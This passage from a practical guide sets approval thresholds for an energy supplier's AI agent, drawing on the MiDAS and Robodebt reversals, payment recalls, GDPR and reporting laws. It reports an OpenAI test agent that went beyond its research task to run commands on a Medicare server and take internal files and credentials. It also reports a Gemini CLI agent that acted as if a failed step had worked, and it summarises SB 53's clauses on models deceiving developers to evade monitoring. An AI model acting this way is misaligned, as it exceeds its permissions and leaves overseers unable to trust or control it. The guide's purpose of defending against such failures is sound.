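| Chance of error (*p*) | Chance of a catch (*q*) | Hours per review (*c*) | Limit in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.1 | 33.3 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.5 | 83.3 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.1 | 166.7 |

Halving the reviewer's catch rate, *q*, doubles the limit, so a company with careless reviewers would give its agent more freedom. The arithmetic is sound, because a review that catches little has little value. But if an action is dangerous, a low *q* is a reason to improve the review or forbid the action, and the formula includes neither option.

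The formula also treats an hour of review as equal to an hour of repair, although reviews arrive steadily and repairs tend to arrive all at once. It assumes that correcting an error during review takes no time, that reviewers introduce no errors, and that waiting for approval does no harm. It uses one catch rate for every kind of error. If reviewers notice swapped digits but miss wrong tariffs that look plausible, and the tariff errors take days to repair, review will save less time than the formula predicts.

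Treating each error as separate, by contrast, makes the calculation understate the value of review. A faulty rule may produce the same mistake in hundreds of bills, and a reviewer who notices the first one can stop the rest.

In the last row of the table, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the limit rises tenfold, so the agent may take actions by itself that would need 160 hours, or four weeks of one person's time, to reverse. This is correct if we count only staff time. There are a tenth as many mistakes to catch, so each must take ten times as long to reverse before the same review saves more time than it takes. But an action that takes 160 hours to reverse has probably affected somebody other than the staff, and *L* doesn't include the effect on them.

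In principle, the supplier could add the harm to the customer, *D*, expressed in equivalent staff-hours. Review is then worthwhile when *p* × *q* × (*L* + *D*) > *c*. An action with *p* = 0.1% and *L* = 20 falls far below the limit of 166.7 hours if only staff time is counted. If the supplier values the harm to the customer at another 200 hours, the total is 220 and review is worthwhile. The decision then depends almost entirely on *D*, which the supplier can't measure from timesheets. This is a good reason not to follow the simple formula when harm to customers is likely to be the larger part of the loss.

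The supplier would also need a lot of evidence to claim an error rate of 0.1%. If staff check *n* randomly chosen actions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. It takes about 300 error-free checks to support a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to support 0.1%, which is 300 hours of work at six minutes per check. A company that hasn't done these checks should keep the lower limit.

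### How small errors accumulate

A limit on single actions misses a common way for automation to become expensive. Correcting one draft bill might take six minutes, well inside any limit discussed so far, but an agent can make the same mistake all night. The hours needed to clean up after a repeated fault are roughly

*H* = *F* + *r* × *d* × *h*

*F* is the fixed work of finding and stopping the fault, *r* is the number of actions the system takes per hour, *d* is the number of hours until somebody notices the fault, and *h* is the staff time for each action. (In the earlier formula for undo windows, *r* was the time an undo takes.) The formula counts every action since the fault began, including correct ones, because staff have to check them all to know which are wrong.

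Suppose the invented supplier accepts a clean-up of up to 16 staff-hours, expects to spend 4 of them finding the fault, reviews its draft bills once every 24 hours, and needs 0.1 staff-hours to fix each bill. Then 16 = 4 + *r* × 24 × 0.1, so *r* = 5, and the agent may make five bill corrections an hour unattended.

The permitted rate depends heavily on how the supplier finds its mistakes. In the first three rows below, the supplier holds every bill in draft until someone has checked it.

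| How the supplier finds the fault | *d* (hours) | *h* (hours) | Corrections allowed per hour | Bills affected before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable check every hour | 1 | 0.1 | 120 | 120 |
| A daily review | 24 | 0.1 | 5 | 120 |
| A daily review, but none from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday | 63 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 120 |
| Customers complain ten days later, after paying | 240 | 1 | 0.05 | 12 |

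With drafts, the supplier can allow up to 120 unchecked bills, since staff could repair that many in 12 hours at six minutes each. A counter that stops the agent at 120 unchecked drafts would enforce the limit more simply than a cap on its speed. The supplier can also let the agent work faster by checking more often. In the last row, the agent could make only about one correction every 20 hours, because late discovery gives faulty bills longer to build up and each then takes an hour to put right.

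The value of *d* should be the longest delay the supplier can reasonably expect. If *d* were the average delay, clean-ups would exceed the limit whenever the fault went unnoticed for longer than usual.

### What two mass reversals show

Two governments have had to reverse very large numbers of automated decisions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify suspected benefit fraud and impose penalties. The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide cases automatically in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

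Staff then re-examined the cases from October 2013 onwards. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results for 62,784 cases in which the person had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of these without an investigator, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. The computer had passed the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The roughly 44,000 reversals led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

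A limit on single decisions would probably not have stopped MiDAS. The agency announced the number of cases and refunds but not the hours spent, so suppose, as a guess, that re-examining a case took half an hour. One case would then fall well under a 16-hour limit, but all 62,784 would take about 31,000 hours, or more than a year's work for 18 people.

MiDAS produced about four fraud cases an hour, averaged over day and night and including the 4,955 cases that people resolved on appeal. That is slower than the five an hour that the invented supplier allows its agent, so speed wasn't the problem either. But the supplier assumed that somebody would notice within 24 hours, and Michigan's automatic decisions went on for nearly two years.

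Complaints would also have been a poor basis for estimating *p* in Michigan. More than nine in ten of these cases never went to appeal, so an official who counted successful appeals would have missed nearly all the wrong findings. Human involvement didn't guarantee a sound result either, since 44% of the cases that investigators had seen were reversed. That rate doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the cases they saw may have differed from the rest.

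Michigan's clean-up grew as it went on. In December 2016, FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had finished reviewing 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them. The following month, the agency announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that it was also reviewing cases in which staff had taken part. By August 2017, the total number of cases was nearly three times the December figure.

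Counting hours of casework would leave out most of what happened to the people accused. Michigan Public (2017) reported that they had faced penalties, lost tax refunds and had money taken from their wages, and that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Refunds owed are no better as a measure of harm. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in May 2017 that it owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*). In the other cases, it had often never collected the penalty, but the people accused had still lived with an official finding of fraud.

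Australia's Robodebt scheme was larger. From 2015 the government looked for welfare overpayments using income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could therefore appear to have earned money while claiming. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. Some never paid, but AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

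People noticed the fault in Robodebt years before the government stopped it. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which Australia's financial regulator, APRA, summarises the public inquiry, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging. An organisation that uses the accumulation formula should therefore measure *d* up to the moment somebody stops the system, which depends on who has the authority to switch it off and whether they are willing to do so.

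Albanese also read out the royal commission's estimate that the scheme cost the government A$971 million to set up, run, suspend and wind back, and saved it A$406 million. AAP reports that the government had expected to save A$4.7 billion. Albanese's party had opposed the scheme, but the cost and savings figures are the commission's own. The A$971 million includes setting up and running the scheme, so it doesn't show the cost of reversing the debts alone.

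By the government's own accounting, Robodebt lost money. The commission did not estimate the scheme's wider costs to society, which it called real but more subjective to measure. It heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme. Those deaths cannot be measured in staff-hours, and correcting the men's accounts later could not reverse them.

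Putting the rest right has taken longer than the scheme lasted. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government paid about A$112 million in settlements in 2022, besides refunding debts or reducing them to zero. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million as compensation for harm, with up to A$60 million more to administer it. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each. People who chose an individual assessment can expect payment from mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averaging. The A$475 million is a negotiated sum for people who registered in time, so it doesn't measure all the harm, but it gives some idea of how much harm a count of refunds would leave out.

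### A separate test for harm to people

The best response to Robodebt and MiDAS is to use the staff-hours test only to measure the organisation's own burden, and to test separately for harm to other people. For each entry in its inventory, the supplier could ask whether a wrong action might leave someone without energy, without money for rent or food, or facing an accusation before staff could correct it. If so, the action needs approval even if staff could reverse it in five minutes.

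This would catch the wrong note about the home ventilator, which a staff-hours limit lets through. It would also split some entries. A correction that lowers a bill is unlikely to leave anyone short of money, but one that adds £270 to a direct debit could, so the supplier might review increases above a set amount.

Testing for harm separately, instead of converting it into hours, keeps the judgement of how serious it is where others can dispute it. With a single number, the supplier would have to decide how many hours of a clerk's time equal a missed rent payment, and few people would notice or question that figure once it was part of the total. However, a separate test will send some actions for review that a single calculation would have released.

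The test also depends on whether staff can imagine circumstances unlike their own. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the agency consider and document which vulnerable people a compliance programme may affect and how it will deal with them, and that it consult advocacy groups when doing so. It also recommends that people affected by an automated decision have a clear path to seek a review. The report is about government benefits, but an energy supplier could ask a debt charity to read its list of actions and point out circumstances its staff may have missed.

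The supplier shouldn't assume that compensation will settle the matter afterwards. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines how organisations responded to real AI incidents and notes that researchers understand much less about repairing harm than about identifying it, including what counts as reparation and how well it works.

### Other weaknesses of the measure

People commonly underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A team that wants its agent to run without interruptions has another reason to estimate low. The supplier can reduce the problem by timing trials instead of estimating, and using the slowest trial rather than the average. After a real mistake, the supplier should compare the hours staff spent fixing it with the hours in the inventory and correct the entry. For security incidents, CISA similarly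 asks agencies for their best estimate at first and an updated one later.

A team can also stay under the limit by splitting the work. If a batch of 1,000 bill corrections would take 100 hours to reverse, somebody may divide it into ten batches of 100, each taking 10 hours. This can happen unintentionally, since an agent may routinely divide large jobs into small ones. To prevent this, the supplier could add up the hours needed to reverse every action that depends on the same rule, data source or instruction, and apply the limit to the total. Google similarly treats all events and alerts that share a root cause as one incident.

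The total also doesn't show who has to do the work. Sixteen hours shared among six clerks is a nuisance, but sixteen hours from the only accountant who understands the ledger could delay the company's accounts. The supplier could set a second limit for anyone who is hard to replace. If the accountant can spare three hours a week, an error that takes four hours of the accountant's time is over the limit, even if the whole repair takes only six. PocketOS is the extreme case, because only Railway could restore the data, however many hours PocketOS's own staff had free.

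AI systems can now do some of the clean-up, so a limit in staff-hours can miss an increase in harm. Suppose a repair agent checks the invented supplier's draft bills so quickly that staff need only 0.01 hours for each, a tenth of the earlier figure. The accumulation formula would then allow 50 corrections an hour instead of five. A fault that lasts 24 hours would still take 16 hours of staff time to repair, but it would affect 1,200 bills instead of 120. If some of those bills reached customers, ten times as many people could lose money with no change in staff-hours.

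Some of the improvement would be real. A quick repair can return a customer's money before the rent is due, and an organisation shouldn't ignore that. But AI repairs can also go wrong. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI coding agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the files disappeared when it tried to move them. When the user asked it to reverse the changes, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly argues that the same failure can cause the damage and spoil the repair, and that recovery may need controls outside the agent.

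The supplier could therefore keep counting the hours people would need without AI help until trials show that the repair agent works on the mistakes in question. After that, it should still count the time staff spend checking the repairs. It should also limit how many customers one fault can affect, because that number doesn't fall when repairs take less staff time.

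## Treating notice to outside parties as a threshold

Extra staff-hours don't help when an outside party has the money and won't give it back. An organisation can cover such cases by requiring approval for any automated action that involves "external notification", but the phrase could describe three different tests:

- Under a *reach test*, an action needs approval if the action itself reaches an outside party.
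- Under a *cooperation test*, it needs approval if reversing it would take an outside party's help or consent.
- Under a *duty-to-tell test*, it needs approval if the organisation would have to tell an outside party that it had gone wrong.

Three mistakes by the invented supplier's agent show how far the tests can disagree.

| Mistake | Reaches an outsider? | Needs an outsider to undo it? | Must the supplier tell an outsider? |
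|---|---|---|---|
| A letter misspells the customer's name | Yes | No, if a corrected letter is good enough | No |
| A bank refund pays £410 instead of £140 | Yes | Yes, the customer has to return £270 | Only if it wants the money back |
| A letter gives a customer's new address to an abusive former partner | Yes | Yes, and even the former partner's help wouldn't be enough | Yes, the customer |

The reach test treats a spelling mistake and a dangerous disclosure alike. The duty-to-tell test flags the disclosure, because data protection law requires the supplier to warn a customer it has put at high risk, but it does not flag the overpayment. The supplier may also have to report the disclosure to a regulator, which is a separate test. The cooperation test gives the most sensible answers here, provided the supplier has decided that a corrected letter counts as an undo.

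All three tests have to work before the action, when nobody knows that the letter is going to the wrong person. The supplier therefore has to consider which mistakes an action of that type could plausibly contain. A leaflet about insulation reveals nothing private whoever opens it, but a letter with account details could. The policy could use wording like this:

- *Reach*: "Hold any action that would deliver information, money or a commitment to someone we cannot instruct, or that would enter or change their systems."
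- *Cooperation*: "Hold any action if we could correct a plausible mistake in it only with the help or consent of someone we cannot instruct, or could not correct it at all."
- *Duty to tell*: "Hold any action if a plausible mistake in it would oblige us, by law, by contract or under our own published promises, to tell someone outside the organisation."

The reach test is the easiest for software to enforce, because software can check a destination before it sends anything. The other two tests depend on someone thinking through the mistakes beforehand and writing the answers in the inventory.

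### What outsiders do with what they receive

Suppose the supplier's agent writes to a customer and quotes 24p per unit of electricity when the real price is 42p. Staff can correct the record and send a second letter within minutes of noticing. By then the customer may have turned down a rival's offer that was cheaper than 42p. She may also have sent a photo of the letter to her sister, who is now relying on it too, and the supplier won't know to send the sister a correction.

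Each of these needs a different remedy. The supplier can compensate the customer for the offer she turned down. It can also ask her to delete the photograph and tell her sister, but it can't make either of them forget the figure.

A manager at the supplier can order a clerk to delete a file and then check that it has gone, but the supplier can only ask a customer to do so. A contract can give the supplier more control. If its printing company has agreed to destroy letters on request, the supplier can instruct it to do so and needn't treat it as an outsider for that purpose. In *When the agent has already acted*, the law firm Bristows advises organisations to work out in advance how they would unwind a completed transaction and who would pay if a third party had to act. The inventory entry is a good place to record both answers.

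Outsiders may also have no way to start a correction themselves. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that an operator can hold a complete technical record of an agent's action while the person affected has no notice of it, no reference number and no way to get it corrected. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, recovery in two, and a way to challenge an action in one. Organisations may have unpublished controls, so the counts don't show how many agents lack them. The supplier can easily avoid the problem in its own letters by printing on each one a reference number and the contact details of someone with the authority to correct it.

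### Recalling a bank payment

In the invented supplier's inventory, the only way to undo a bank refund is to ask the customer to send the money back. Payment systems also have formal recall procedures, but their rules leave much of the decision to other people.

Suppose the supplier also has customers in Ireland and pays their refunds by SEPA credit transfer, the standard way to move euros between European bank accounts. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook* (2024) sets out two procedures, and the Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) compares them because banks and customers had been confusing the two.

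| | Recall | Request for recall by the originator |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Duplicate payment, technical problem or fraud | Any other reason, including a wrong amount or wrong account number |
| Who starts it | The payer's bank, with or without a request from the payer | The payer, through its bank |
| Time limit | 10 banking business days, or 13 months for fraud | 13 months |
| Whose consent it needs | Depends on national law and the payee's contract with their bank | The payee's |
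| Time to reply | 15 banking business days | 15 banking business days |

If the agent pays an Irish customer €410 instead of €140, the error is in the amount, so the customer decides whether to return the extra €270. The supplier's bank has to warn the supplier that requesting the money back doesn't guarantee repayment. Only one request is allowed for each payment. If the customer doesn't answer within 15 banking business days (about three weeks), the customer's bank must treat the silence as a refusal.

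The supplier should plan on needing the payee's consent, because the clarification paper lists "wrong amount" among the reasons that require it. The supplier might still argue that an AI agent's mistake is a technical problem, which would allow a recall and might avoid the need for consent.

If the agent pays the correct €140 twice, the supplier's bank can recall the second payment as a duplicate. Some payees' banks may return the money at once, while others have to ask their customer first. The payee's bank will refuse if the account is closed or doesn't hold enough. The time limit is only 10 banking business days, and customers are less likely to report an extra refund than missing money, so the supplier would have to compare its payments with what it owes at least once a week.

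Even a successful recall may return less than the supplier sent, because the payee's bank can deduct a fee, which may include losses on currency conversion. A recall also takes staff time. *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banking body CFONB, describes a recall as a request for a refund that involves "numerous manual interventions". The supplier should therefore record a SEPA refund as compensable at best, and as dependent on the payee's consent when the amount or account number is wrong.

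A recall cancels a payment if it arrives before the banks settle it, but instant transfers settle within seconds. The supplier could make refunds more dependably reversible by holding each one for a day before sending it to the bank. Its refunds in pounds go through other payment systems with their own rules, so they need a separate entry.

### When the law makes notice part of the correction

Unlike with a payment, the supplier may have to contact outsiders about personal data even if it needs nothing from them. Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies when an organisation corrects, erases or restricts the use of someone's data under that person's GDPR rights. The organisation must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also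 tell them who those recipients are. The UK kept the same rule after it left the EU.

In the earlier example, a note wrongly says that a household no longer relies on a home ventilator. The supplier might send the local network company, which repairs the power lines, a nightly list of homes with medical equipment. A clerk can delete the note in seconds, but once that night's list has gone out, the network company's list is wrong too. If the household asks the supplier to correct its record, Article 19 requires the supplier to tell the network company about the correction. The undo route in the inventory should include a call to the network company, and the staff-hours count should include the time that call takes.

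A narrow reading of Article 19 might not cover an error that a clerk notices and fixes before the customer has asked for anything. The supplier would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the GDPR separately requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data, and the household is in the same danger whoever spots the mistake.

The GDPR's "recipients" also include companies that handle data on the supplier's instructions, such as its printing company. If only the printing company needs to know about a correction, the correction would pass the cooperation test, because the supplier can order the change. Article 19 still requires the supplier to notify the printing company.

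The GDPR doesn't define "disproportionate effort" in hours, and the supplier can't substitute its own limit on staff hours. One call to a network company is clearly proportionate. If wrong data had gone to 5,000 landlords, the supplier would have to weigh the work of telling them against the harm the error could do to the customer. The supplier can't notify recipients it doesn't know about, so the entry for any action that changes personal data should list where the data goes next.

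Article 19 doesn't guarantee that the network company will read the message or update its list. If an error could endanger someone, the supplier should ask for confirmation and keep the entry open until it arrives.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. It found a way to run commands on the server behind Medicare's statistics service, retrieved internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's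 medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia |
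| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff saw the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* dates the breach to 18 June, the date in California when it happened. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it.

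Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI doesn't seem to have arrived at a reliable account after four weeks of checking. Its email said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later public statement, which IT-Online reproduces, said the model had retrieved credentials. An early notice would probably have needed correcting too, but it would have let Services Australia close the hole a month sooner.

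Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. An outside party can't start repairing its side of a mistake until it knows about the mistake, so a delay in telling it adds to the harm just as a delay in noticing does. A notice rule therefore needs a deadline, which should be counted from when staff first suspect a mistake.

The rule also needs a named owner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as explaining that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". They emailed an address for security tip-offs from the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Whatever Altman knew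 by then, someone should have been responsible for deciding who in the government needed to be told and checking that they had been. Some of the delay was on the Australian side, where Services Australia rated the incident low-impact and took until 19 September to get word to the prime minister's office.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies the affected party before it fully understands what happened, and that it had reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The invented supplier could adopt a rule such as "The duty manager tells the affected person by phone within 24 hours of the first suspicion, gives whatever facts we have, and records who took the call." The 24 hours is illustrative, but the rule should set some time limit.

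The case also shows why the suggested wording on the duty to tell covers more than legal duties. Kwon described OpenAI's notices as voluntary, and Head Topics reports that the agent had broken no current law, so a test limited to legal duties could have allowed an intrusion into a national health portal.

### Exceptions for routine messages

A strict reach test would flag every calendar invitation for checking. Suppose the supplier's agent also books engineers' visits and sends 400 invitations a day. At one minute each, checking them would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly a clerk's whole day. The clerk would probably soon stop reading them properly. Shi and DiFranzo recommend saving people's attention for steps that are consequential, uncertain or likely to affect others.

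Waghmare and Sufi provide some evidence of the burden. They counted how often various approval gates would have stopped an AI agent during 1,209 ordinary runs on two published benchmarks. Their own gate would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt.

A looser gate that held only high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 requests for approval. In 29 runs, the researchers could also trace a successful attack on the agent to a particular action. The looser gate would have held that action in nine of those runs. The researchers' own gate would have held it in all 29, although 11 of the 29 depended on treating a request for a web page as a way for data to leave. Both gates covered many kinds of change besides messages to outsiders, so these figures give only a rough idea of how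 many approval requests a reach test would produce.

An organisation could reduce the burden with three kinds of exception, but each gives up some protection. Nobody appears to have measured how many mistakes they would let through.

The supplier could let the agent write freely to anyone who has agreed to be contacted. Waghmare and Sufi's gate has a similar exception for destinations on a list that the organisation has approved. Their experiment left the list empty, so it doesn't show how many prompts the exception would save. The exception removes the check on what the message contains, and agreement goes out of date. The abusive former partner may once have shared the account and could still be on the list. The agent could then send them the supplier's most dangerous letter unchecked. Suspending the exception for 30 days after any change to a customer's address or household would reduce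 that risk.

When the agent uses a **fixed template** whose wording staff have approved in advance, it can't invent a promise or add a paragraph about someone else's account. But the supplier no longer checks whether this customer should receive the letter, or whether the details the agent fills in are right. A correctly worded disconnection warning can still go to a household that has paid. The exception suits templates that would do little harm if sent to the wrong person, and any template with an amount or an address in it needs a separate rule for those fields.

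Exempting automatic emails, such as a supplier's notice that it has closed an account, from the threshold keeps routine record-keeping from stopping at every step. But recipients act on these emails as readily as on deliberate messages. A customer who reads that her account has closed may sign a contract with a competitor that afternoon. The exemption should cover only notices that the recipient could ignore, or mistakenly believe, without loss.

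Calendar invitations show how these exceptions can overlap. The calendar program sends an invitation automatically when the agent adds a guest to an appointment, so the invitation could pass as an incidental notice. But most invitations have a notes field that accepts any text, and an agent could put a customer's account details there. The supplier could exempt an invitation if the customer asked for the visit, the address hasn't changed in the last 30 days and the notes field contains only approved wording. That would release nearly all of the 400 invitations each day. It would also release an invitation with the wrong date, and a customer might take a day off work to wait for an engineer who never comes.

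## Using regulatory reporting duties as a threshold

Organisations must report some mistakes to a public authority as well as to the people affected. An organisation can use this duty as a threshold, treating an action as practically irreversible if the law would require it to report a plausible error in that action to an authority. The policy could read: "Hold any action if the law would require us to report a plausible mistake in it to a public authority."

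A shorter wording, such as "actions that involve a regulator", would also cover routine filings. For example, the invented energy supplier's software might send the energy regulator a monthly count of complaints. The software is meant to send this count, and a correct count doesn't report anybody's mistake. If the count is wrong, the supplier can normally send a corrected one. A filing needs its own entry in the inventory, and the reach test already covers it because it goes to an outside party. A routine correction to a filing shouldn't count as a report under the reporting test. Otherwise the test would hold every filing the supplier makes, since any of them might need correcting.

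### Four duties and where they draw the line

Reporting laws differ in whom they bind, what they count and how quickly they want to know.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Numerical criteria | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | None | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible |
| DORA (EU financial firms) | A major incident affecting computer systems | Several, including 10% of clients and €100,000 | 4 hours after classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
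| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | None | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, for one kind of incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

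Article 33 of the GDPR covers breaches of security that lead to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, including by accident, so a letter put in the wrong envelope can count. The report must give the approximate number of people affected where possible, but the law sets no minimum. A breach that affects one person must be reported if the risk to that person is real. The UK has the same rule.

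The EU may soon raise this threshold. Under a proposal described by LexBlog (2025), organisations would report only breaches "likely to result in a high risk", and would have 96 hours to do so. The member states backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), but only as a negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position. The 72-hour rule was still the law in November 2026.

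DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, relies much more on numbers. It applies to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms, and a supplementary regulation (2024/1772) sets out how to classify an incident. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss or crosses at least two of these lines:

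- It affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients. (There are similar limits for transactions and for other financial firms.)
- It costs the firm more than €100,000.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or stops a service that supports a critical function for more than 2 hours.
- It affects two or more EU countries.
- It damages data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
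- It harms the firm's reputation, for example through press coverage or repeated complaints.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in hiring, credit scoring and running power supplies. It covers serious incidents, which are those that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "irreversible", so an organisation that uses this duty as its threshold still has to decide what the word means.

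The EU adopted an amendment to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates, but an organisation can already use its criteria as a test.

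SB 53 binds companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
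- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The limits of 50 people and $1 billion belong here, and they apply to harm from a single incident in which the model helps to make certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

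Someone who writes a threshold should work from the law itself, because summaries can differ from it. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the catastrophic limit as more than 50 deaths and says reports are due within 15 days of the incident. The signed law also counts serious injuries, and its 15 days run from discovery. The analysis may describe an earlier draft. The start date could matter a great deal, because OpenAI took about eight weeks to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. A 15-day deadline that ran from the incident would have passed before anyone at the company knew about the breach.

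### From a duty to a rule for letters

To turn a reporting duty into a rule for one action, someone first has to name a specific error. "Sends a wrong letter" is too vague because it could mean misspelling a name or revealing a customer's illness to a stranger. Suppose the hypothetical supplier's agent prepares a mailing from a list of addresses and a list of account details. If a row is missing from the address list, every customer below the gap gets somebody else's letter.

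The supplier next checks which duties apply to it. DORA doesn't apply, because the supplier isn't a financial firm. Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't either, since the Act's high-risk category covers safety components in electricity supply but not software that writes to customers about their accounts. Nor does SB 53, which covers only companies that train frontier models. That leaves Article 33 and any reporting duties in the supplier's energy licence. The check has to cover more than the obvious regulator, because one system can fall under several sets of rules. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, notes that a single retail assistant could raise concerns under data protection, network security, financial, online safety, competition and consumer rules at once.

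Applying Article 33's criteria is harder, because there is no number to look up. The supplier has to decide what a stranger could learn from each kind of letter and whether that is likely to put the customer at risk. A misdirected insulation leaflet reveals a name at most. A letter saying that someone in the house depends on a ventilator reveals health information, and the supplier would be wise to treat even one as reportable. Ordinary account letters fall in between. A stranger who sees one customer's electricity use will probably do nothing with it, but the risk that somebody is harmed grows with the number of letters that go astray.

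The supplier can estimate how many letters it would take. If a share *s* of misdirected letters would put the customer at risk, and a fault misdirects *n* of them, the chance that at least one does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

Suppose the supplier wants to keep that chance at 5% or below. With invented values for *s*, the largest batches would be:

| Letters in the batch | Share that would put the customer at risk if misdirected | Largest batch |
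|---|---|---|
| All kinds mixed together | 1 in 500 | 25 |
| Ordinary account letters only | 1 in 10,000 | 512 |
| Letters with health details | All of them | None |

Once the sensitive letters are removed from the mixed batch, the agent can send about twenty times as many of the others. The rule might then be: "Hold every letter that mentions health, debt, bank details or a new address. Send other account letters without approval, but pause after 500 until a clerk has checked a sample against the customer records." Like the staff-hours limit, the 500-letter limit has to apply to the running total, not to each batch.

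The 5% and the values of *s* do not come from the law, so a data protection authority could disagree with both. The formula also assumes that risky letters occur at random. A mailing to everyone who is behind on payments would break that assumption, because each letter reveals a debt.

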